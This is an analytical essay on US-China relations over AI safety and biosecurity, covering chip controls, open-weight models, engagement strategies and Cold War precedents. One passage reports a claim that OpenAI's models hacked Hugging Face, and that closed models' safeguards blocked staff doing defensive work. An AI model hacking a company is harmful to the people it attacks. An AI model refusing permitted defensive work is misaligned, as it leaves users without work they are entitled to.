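On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. Two Chinese ministries objected. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the two sides could not resolve the matter. After the summit, Trump said that only older chips should go to China and that selling none would also be acceptable.

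Chip controls affect the safety talks because computing power determines how quickly each side can build better models. Washington wants to slow China's AI development while asking China to cooperate on the technology's dangers. Cui Fan, an economist at a Beijing university, described the American aim as managing risks jointly while keeping the lead, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Bessent's remarks support that reading.

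The White House has also accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology. By training a new model on the answers of a rival's model, a developer can copy some of its abilities without stealing any files. The new model may acquire the knowledge without all the safeguards, so copying could increase the risk of biological misuse as well as reduce the rival's profits. But an American official who raises this as a safety issue is also protecting American companies, and Chinese officials will notice that.

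People split differently over open-weight models. In July 2026 China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, presenting it to developing nations as an alternative to dependence on a few American companies. Pakistan, a founding member, told the Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Developing countries make a similar complaint about export controls in the BWC talks.

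Some Western companies also defend open models. Clement Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, told the Security Council that OpenAI's models had hacked the company in the summer of 2026. When its staff tried to use closed American models for defence, the models' safeguards blocked them, so they used an open Chinese model instead. Delangue thinks concentrating AI in a few companies and countries is a bigger risk than powerful AI itself.

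This argument is strong in cybersecurity, where defenders often need the same knowledge as attackers and can repair a system within hours. It is weaker in biology, because vaccinating people takes much longer and a research hospital that needs an unrestricted model could apply for supervised access. The reasonable compromise would be to publish most models openly but hold back those that give substantial help with dangerous pathogens. Governments would still have to agree on how much help is too much, and Chinese companies would be suspicious of any threshold that excluded their best model.

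### Can the talks stay separate from the rivalry?

Bessent says the agreement on military AI has "nothing to do with competition" because both countries gain if humans stay in control. The same reasoning applies to bioterrorism, since a successful attack would help neither government. Biden and Xi reached their understanding on nuclear weapons when the United States was already restricting China's access to advanced chips. The new chip rule of November 2026 did not stop the Shenzhen summit either, though that may be partly because the leaders avoided the subject. Neither Trump's opening remarks nor China's account of the summit mentioned chips.

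Cooperation on drugs offers a more practical precedent. In August 2026 China arrested 21 of its citizens for making and distributing chemicals that drug producers in North America use. According to the White House, China acted on information from American law enforcement. A warning about biological misuse would require roughly the same cooperation, with police in one country passing details about private individuals to a rival government that then acts on them. Cui also cites fentanyl as proof that the two countries can work together when their interests coincide.

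The comparison has limits. Smugglers ship goods and move money repeatedly, so investigators get many chances to find them. Someone who asks an AI model about pathogens may have broken no law. The White House had also spent years pressing China on fentanyl, but it has shown no comparable interest in biological misuse.

The first argument against separation is that the governments held their September session inside the trade negotiations, where either side can slow progress on one subject to gain something on another. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and a quarrel over tariffs or chips could easily lead either government to cancel the next AI meeting. Democrats won control of both houses of Congress in November, which may also make it harder for Trump to keep promises to China.

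Safety cooperation also reveals what AI models can do. If American officials explained exactly how a model had helped testers with a difficult biological task, Chinese officials would learn something about how good the model was. Trump has shown little interest in sharing such details. He told reporters in September that when you are leading, "you don't open it up to each other", and that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", according to CBS News. Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell University, told ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe, but the value they place on AI in their competition makes aggressive joint action very difficult.

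Nathan Paxton of NTI argues that suspicion can also spread from one subject to another. American officials who call Chinese models "dangerous" because hackers use them, as Bessent did the day after the summit, will be inclined to distrust Chinese assurances about biology. Chinese officials who see safety rules as a way to preserve the American lead will doubt the motives behind a request to restrict open weights.

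Both sides of this argument are partly right, because some subjects are easier to separate from the rivalry than others. An agreement on open weights would be very hard to separate, since it would decide which companies can sell or give away their models. Exchanging test methods is somewhat easier. Warnings about individuals who seek help with dangerous pathogens should be the easiest, because they need no decision on chips or open models and reveal little about either country's technology. The two governments could write such warnings into the definition of an incident before the channel opens.

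## The case for and against engagement

American specialists mostly accept that biological risk crosses borders, but they disagree about whether working with China reduces it. At the Livermore workshop in March 2026, participants in the session on international partnerships described widespread pessimism about cooperation with Russia and China, citing disinformation, rivalry and less candour in meetings between officials. Some participants replied that it would be a mistake to wait for better relations, because many of the most successful arms control agreements took shape during intense confrontation. They also argued that if the United States doesn't propose standards, other countries will propose ones it dislikes.

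Buchanan and colleagues don't report how many participants took each side or which past agreements they had in mind. In the wider debate, Americans hold three main positions, and the Chinese government has its own.

### Engage now

NTI takes the most urgent position. On the day Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, it said it was imperative that they start work on AI and biological weapons immediately. NTI argues, much as the Livermore participants who opposed waiting did, that the technology is moving quickly and that governments that delay will lose the chance to shape the rules.

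*Engaging China on Bioweapons and Beyond* (Pilch, 2020) made a broader case for engagement early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Pilch, who directs a programme on chemical and biological weapons at the Middlebury Institute in California, thinks working with China is the only way to be sure that it has no weapons programme. He would start with open scientific exchange and then add agreed measures such as near real-time reports on serious outbreaks, visits between laboratories and joint exercises.

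ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* proposes a more cautious version. It advises the two governments to keep DNA screening out of the BWC and WHO, where it would get caught up in old disputes about inspections and cheating. Each country would instead act at home and tell the other what it had done.

Talks can also be useful even if China concedes nothing. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former US officials think AI safety talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Bessent has said the talks could cover the spread of biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

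The strongest objection to engagement is that China often refuses to talk, or stops talking when something else goes wrong. In 2022 the State Department reported that Chinese officials had declined, for the second year in a row, to meet their US counterparts about biological weapons concerns (The Washington Times, 2022). Kimmel, a former US diplomat, recalls that China also pulled back from contact after NATO bombed its embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after a US surveillance plane collided with a Chinese jet in 2001. Even when the two governments reach an agreement, it can fail. In 2015 they promised not to support the hacking of trade secrets for commercial advantage, but the promise didn't last, partly because neither side trusted the other to judge what a hacker intended. A promise about biological research would have the same weakness, since the Biological Weapons Convention also depends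 on judging purpose.

This reply is a strong objection to Pilch's plan, which would require China to keep admitting American visitors to its laboratories through every crisis. It is a weaker objection to ChinaTalk's plan, because a domestic screening rule stays in force even when a dialogue collapses.

### Restrict and compete

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, wants Congress to pass the SIRA Act. The bill would restrict federally funded research collaboration with organisations on US government restricted lists, using the same rules for every agency. In the committee's *How to Stop China’s Theft of Taxpayer-Funded Research* (2026), Moolenaar argues that taxpayers should not pay for work with organisations the US government considers security risks. He also rejects the objection that universities can police themselves. The committee supported its case with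 more than 700 pages of investigators' records on scientists who hid Chinese appointments, salaries and recruitment deals.

The policy is already taking effect. Six days after that report, the Pentagon announced that audits of major universities had led to the end of more than 80 collaborations, according to a press release from the House Select Committee on the CCP, *Moolenaar* (2026).

Sobolik (2025), of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, goes further in *Pathogen as Policy*. He points out that China's military works with biomedical laboratories across the country. He wants Washington to sanction more Chinese biotechnology companies, make Chinese owners sell their American biotechnology subsidiaries, and stop US drug makers from buying companies that a foreign adversary controls. Under his plan, Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes, would pay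 for mRNA vaccines and similar products only if they were made in the United States. He would also test travellers for pathogens at more airports, which would help against an outbreak whatever its cause.

The security argument against engagement is that exchange may strengthen a rival's biotechnology, which its army could later use. In an article included in the workshop's annotated reading list (Graham, Keay and colleagues, 2026), Al Mauroni and Glenn Cross argue that China could quickly turn its large civilian industry to military use if its leaders chose to, although public sources don't prove that it has an active weapons programme. Exchange may also help a government hide a violation, because it can show visitors its open laboratories while it does weapons work elsewhere.

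The committee's records are good evidence that some scientists concealed ties to China, but a hidden salary may have nothing to do with pathogens. Sobolik's evidence on weapons is weaker. He warns of a virus that would attack certain ethnic groups and spare Han Chinese, citing Chinese military scholars who have written about such weapons. Their writing doesn't show that China can make one, and human populations overlap so much genetically that such a virus would be very hard to target. He also cites two Chinese nationals whom US prosecutors charged in 2025 with smuggling a crop fungus, and infers that Beijing wants the ability to attack American food. But one of them said he had planned to study the fungus at the University of Michigan laboratory where his girlfriend worked.

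Even FDD, a hawkish Washington think tank that distrusts China's intentions, told the US International Trade Commission that the Chinese military is probably not developing offensive biological weapons now (FDD 2026).

Critics of broad restrictions acknowledge that some exchanges are dangerous. In their June 2026 agreement, participants in the health care dialogue asked governments to separate genuine security risks from "over-securitization" that blocks legitimate science. According to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, they noted that by some accounts China now hosts nearly half of the world's clinical trials of innovative drugs. Cutting ties therefore protects the United States but also deprives it of knowledge. *Rethinking science diplomacy and global biosecurity* (Namdeo and Zhang, 2024) adds that the pursuit of national advantage can make scientists and officials less open,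 which may raise the risk for everyone.

The Livermore participants worried that China gains from open American data while revealing little in return, but some thought complete disengagement was unrealistic in the near term because American companies, universities and health systems are so entangled with China. Restrictions are therefore easier to defend if they target particular institutions, data or experiments for a stated reason than if they ban nearly all Chinese partners.

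### Start with willing states

A third group would write strong rules with friendly countries and bring China in later. Several Livermore participants supported this because a few states can block any large body that works by consensus, as has happened in the BWC working group. They preferred strict rules among capable, like-minded countries to a weak text that everyone could accept, though they still wanted universal institutions in the long run.

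Goldsmith applies the idea to commercial and research laboratories. Allied countries would adopt common criteria for assessing risk and conditions for reporting it, so that a customer couldn't go wherever checks were loosest to have a dangerous agent developed. The United States would seek China's collaboration in good faith, even if Beijing objected to the reach of the standards. Asia Society's *Pathogens Have the World's Attention*, published during Biden's presidency, expressed hope that American leadership on biosecurity might even push China to cooperate.

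But China may not want to join a system designed without it. Namdeo and Zhang argue that one country cannot apply its biosafety and biosecurity rules unchanged in another, because resources and research cultures differ. They cite scientists from the Middle East and North Africa who warned that regulations, a fence and a certificate on the wall do not make a laboratory safe. A Chinese official could accept the purpose of an allied standard and still resent having no part in writing it. The Tianjin guidelines avoided this problem because the drafters started from a Chinese text.

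The case for engaging China depends largely on whether a measure gives some protection when only some countries join. If 20 allied countries check DNA orders, a terrorist has fewer places to buy from, even if China stays out. But a ban on mirror life protects nobody if one outsider ignores it, which is partly why RAND would begin engagement with China on that issue.

### China's official view

Chinese officials say their country is willing to cooperate but faces American obstruction. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs calls a verification mechanism the most effective way to ensure compliance with the BWC and build mutual trust. In its 2026 statement on the treaty, the ministry regretted the failure of the inspection protocol without naming the United States, although Chinese officials have blamed Washington elsewhere.

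The same theme appears in Chinese statements on the wider relationship. Liu Haixing, who heads the Communist Party's international department, told a Track 1.5 meeting in Beijing in August 2026 that the two countries should reject zero-sum games and keep expanding their common interests, according to Global Times. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said in September that the AI dialogue is based on respect, fairness and reciprocity, and that the UN should play a central role in governing AI. State media can be blunter, and Kimmel mentions an opinion article accusing the United States of confusing AI safety with a geopolitical blockade.

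Some Chinese scientists share the grievance. A commentary in the South China Morning Post described their fear of losing access to knowledge, research materials and equipment that have both civilian and military uses. The complaint is well founded because Washington ended the protocol talks in 2001 and has since closed databases and barred partners on a large scale.

But China has also declined the meetings on its compliance and withheld laboratory records after COVID-19. The Foreign Ministry points out that China has submitted a declaration under the BWC every year since 1989, but Pilch notes that the public can't read these declarations. He also quotes the State Department's finding that none of them has disclosed a past offensive programme, though he considers the public evidence for such a programme inconclusive. Beijing could publish its declarations without any concession from Washington,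 and doing so would make its appeals for reciprocity much more persuasive.

### The Cold War record

The Livermore argument about arms control is partly right. The Limited Test Ban Treaty came ten months after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, but the United States and the Soviet Union concluded the BWC and their first limits on nuclear missiles in 1972, when tension was easing. Negotiators can do useful work during a confrontation, but finishing it often takes a political decision. In a case study for CSIS, the historian Melvyn Leffler similarly found that decisions by leaders in Washington and Moscow opened the way to cooperation in particular areas, and that US presidents sought it where it served American interests.

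The smallpox eradication campaign is the best precedent for cooperation on disease. The health journalist Nellie Bristol, who studied it for CSIS, found that the American and Soviet governments both wanted prestige as well as fewer infections. The United States hoped to repair the damage the Vietnam War had done to its reputation, while the Soviet Union wanted to display its medical skill. WHO let health workers from many countries work together every day, somewhat removed from their governments' disputes.

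The smallpox campaign was also unusually easy to separate from military secrets. Vaccinating villages didn't require access to weapons laboratories, and everyone could see whether cases were falling. But the campaign did not restrain the Soviet military. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet weapons programme, said after he emigrated to the United States in 1992 that the programme had prepared smallpox as a weapon. Eradication made such a weapon more dangerous because countries stopped vaccinating.

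**Scientific exchange.** American and Soviet scientists kept looking for ways to collaborate in the 1960s as political relations deteriorated. *Finding Safe Zones for Science*, an article on US–China science by Valerie Karplus, Granger Morgan and David Victor in *Issues in Science and Technology*, describes the links these scientists built as fragile but highly useful. It says that scientists who had worked across the Iron Curtain later helped their governments with difficult issues. It gives few details, but the Pugwash scientists' work on detecting nuclear tests fits the description.

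These contacts did not reveal that the Soviet Union was breaking the BWC, a treaty it had helped to negotiate. It ran a vast secret weapons programme, much of it inside institutes that were civilian in name. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. In 1988 Soviet doctors visited the United States and repeated this story to American scientists, some of whom found it plausible. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible, and a team of American and Russian researchers then showed that the victims had been downwind of the site.

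So exchange first helped a false account gain a respectful hearing, and later helped scientists correct it after the government in Moscow changed. This supports the warning about giving cover to a violator, but it is not a good argument for cutting contact, since isolation wouldn't have exposed the programme either. Western governments got their first detailed inside account of it from a defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, in 1989.

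### How far China resembles the Soviet Union

Pilch argues that the comparison fails because the two countries' motives differ. The Soviet Union broke the treaty because it wanted an unconventional advantage over the United States. China's strategy relies on technology and on investment in developing countries, so it would lose partners and influence if it were caught breaking the treaty. Exposure might also cause unrest at home, because Japan attacked Chinese people with biological weapons during the Second World War and many Chinese still abhor such weapons. China also has military options that are more predictable than biological weapons.

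This is a reasonable account of what China would lose if caught. But the Soviet Union also cared about its reputation and relied on secrecy. FDD instead sees the wartime history as a reason for Beijing's close interest in the military uses of biotechnology.

Mauroni and Cross worry that China might use a limited biological weapon against a specific target during a regional war, unlike the Soviet Union, which planned to spray whole cities. American threats to retaliate would be less credible than they would be against a weaker state, because China is a major nuclear power. A few months later, Cross and Seth Carus argued that fears of a biological arms race are overstated, since states have struggled to find military uses for these weapons and still have to test and deliver them. The two articles are compatible, because most governments may have no interest in biological weapons while one or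 two remain worth watching.

Two lessons from the Cold War apply fairly directly to China. Rivals can cooperate against a disease when each has its own reason to want it gone, and such cooperation is almost no evidence of whether either is obeying a weapons ban.

Other Cold War conditions no longer hold. WHO gave the superpowers neutral ground, but the United States has since left the organization. The American and Chinese economies are also far more connected than the American and Soviet ones were, so there are more useful contacts to lose and more opportunities for theft. Kimmel sees another difference in arms control, where China seems to be racing to match American nuclear forces before it accepts limits on them. It may likewise resist limits on AI while it is behind.

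Pilch's model for engagement has become less workable. He proposed building on Cooperative Threat Reduction, which had also worked with China, but Beijing has since joined Moscow in accusing that programme of biological warfare. He suggested moving the work to another agency if its military connection caused trouble, but a new agency would probably face the same suspicion.

### Safe zones for science

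In their plan, published in the autumn of 2021, Karplus, Morgan and Victor ask how much more the two countries would gain by working together in a given field of research than by working separately, and how likely the work is to cause a political quarrel.

| | Little to gain from cooperation | Much to gain from cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| **High political risk** | Quantum encryption: expect little, but watch for openings | The origins of COVID-19: proceed only with careful political design |
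| **Low political risk** | Wind power: a mature technology with little left to share | Basic biology, genomics and astronomy: the safe zone |

Scientists can sometimes move a subject into the safe zone by changing the question. For example, the two countries could run a joint programme to control future diseases that pass from animals to people, instead of investigating where COVID-19 came from. Where the risk can't be avoided, the paper recommends "political engineering", giving powerful groups at home a reason to defend the project. American research on capturing carbon from coal plants, for instance, involved universities and companies from West Virginia to New Mexico. When relations worsened, the American and Chinese teams could work separately and still coordinate.

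The evidence for the plan is modest. Each field's position on the chart is the writers' own estimate. The main example is the US-China Clean Energy Research Center, an Obama-era consortium that produced papers and patents. Its coal programme survived the tensions of Trump's first term, but the governments did not renew it after 2020. This shows that a well-designed project can last through several bad years. It is weaker evidence for work on pathogens, because an energy laboratory doesn't have to prove that it isn't making a weapon.

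The chart put genomics in the safe zone in 2021, but less than four years later NIH closed its genetic databases to Chinese institutions. Karplus, Morgan and Victor had warned that subjects can move on the chart as technology and politics change. But joint papers have declined even in fields as harmless as water treatment, so choosing a safe subject may do little to protect a collaboration when officials restrict whole countries. The proposed programme on animal diseases would now conflict with the US ban on funding life sciences research in China.

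An earlier CSIS study, *Advancing U.S.-China Health Security Cooperation in an Era of Strategic Competition*, sorted health projects in a similar way and placed biosafety and biosecurity among the areas with high benefits but larger political obstacles. Laboratory safety therefore probably belongs in the difficult corner of the chart, where a project needs protection from the start.

### The CSIS playbook

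CSIS's playbook, by Ryan Hass, Ryan McElveen and Lily McElwee, is more concerned with how to get governments to act. Its authors doubt that cooperation will grow from the bottom up while both capitals view it with hostility, and make four recommendations:

1. Treat coordination as compatible with competition, so that neither side expects concessions elsewhere in return.
2. Have the leaders choose a few priorities and use their summits to force officials to make progress.
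3. Find a venue that neither country controls.
4. Use Track II talks to find openings, provided that participants report back to their governments.

The first recommendation addresses the common American objection that Beijing exploits Washington's wish for help to demand softer policies on other issues. The second draws on the fentanyl talks. Senators from both parties pressed Xi on the drug's chemical ingredients in October 2023, Biden and Xi agreed on police cooperation a month later, and the two leaders reviewed the results at their next summit. American overdose deaths fell over the period, and CSIS credits the process with saving lives, though other causes may have contributed to the decline.

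The paper's example of the third is Gavi, an international alliance that supplies vaccines to poorer countries. The United States and China could not work together on a COVID-19 vaccine, but both gave substantially to Gavi. Such an arrangement can pay for vaccines, but it gives neither country information about what is happening in the other's laboratories.

The playbook has more evidence behind it than the safe-zones plan. CSIS and Brookings commissioned four historical studies, on smallpox, US–Soviet relations, US–China work on HIV, and the 2014 Ebola epidemic. They held workshops and tried out their ideas at a four-day meeting on farming and climate in Bellagio, Italy, in March 2024. The organisers found that long meetings, shared walks and a flexible agenda helped people talk. They could not tell whether a neutral country was a better location, since Chinese guests needed visas for Italy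 and Americans didn't.

All four studies examine cooperation that took place. Without failed attempts for comparison, it is hard to tell which conditions made it possible. The HIV programme is also a poor guide to cooperation between rivals, because US policy at the time was to draw China into the international system. The Bellagio meeting produced ideas for joint work on water-stressed farmland and food waste, areas where neither side suspects the other of developing weapons.

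The recommendation about summits has the most direct use in biosecurity. Trump and Xi could tell their health agencies to name emergency contacts for outbreaks, then ask at the next summit whether anyone had tested the line. Officials would have a deadline, and missing it would risk embarrassing their leaders. But this recommendation also has the hardest condition to meet, because both presidents must choose the subject, and in 2026 they chose AI, trade and fentanyl.
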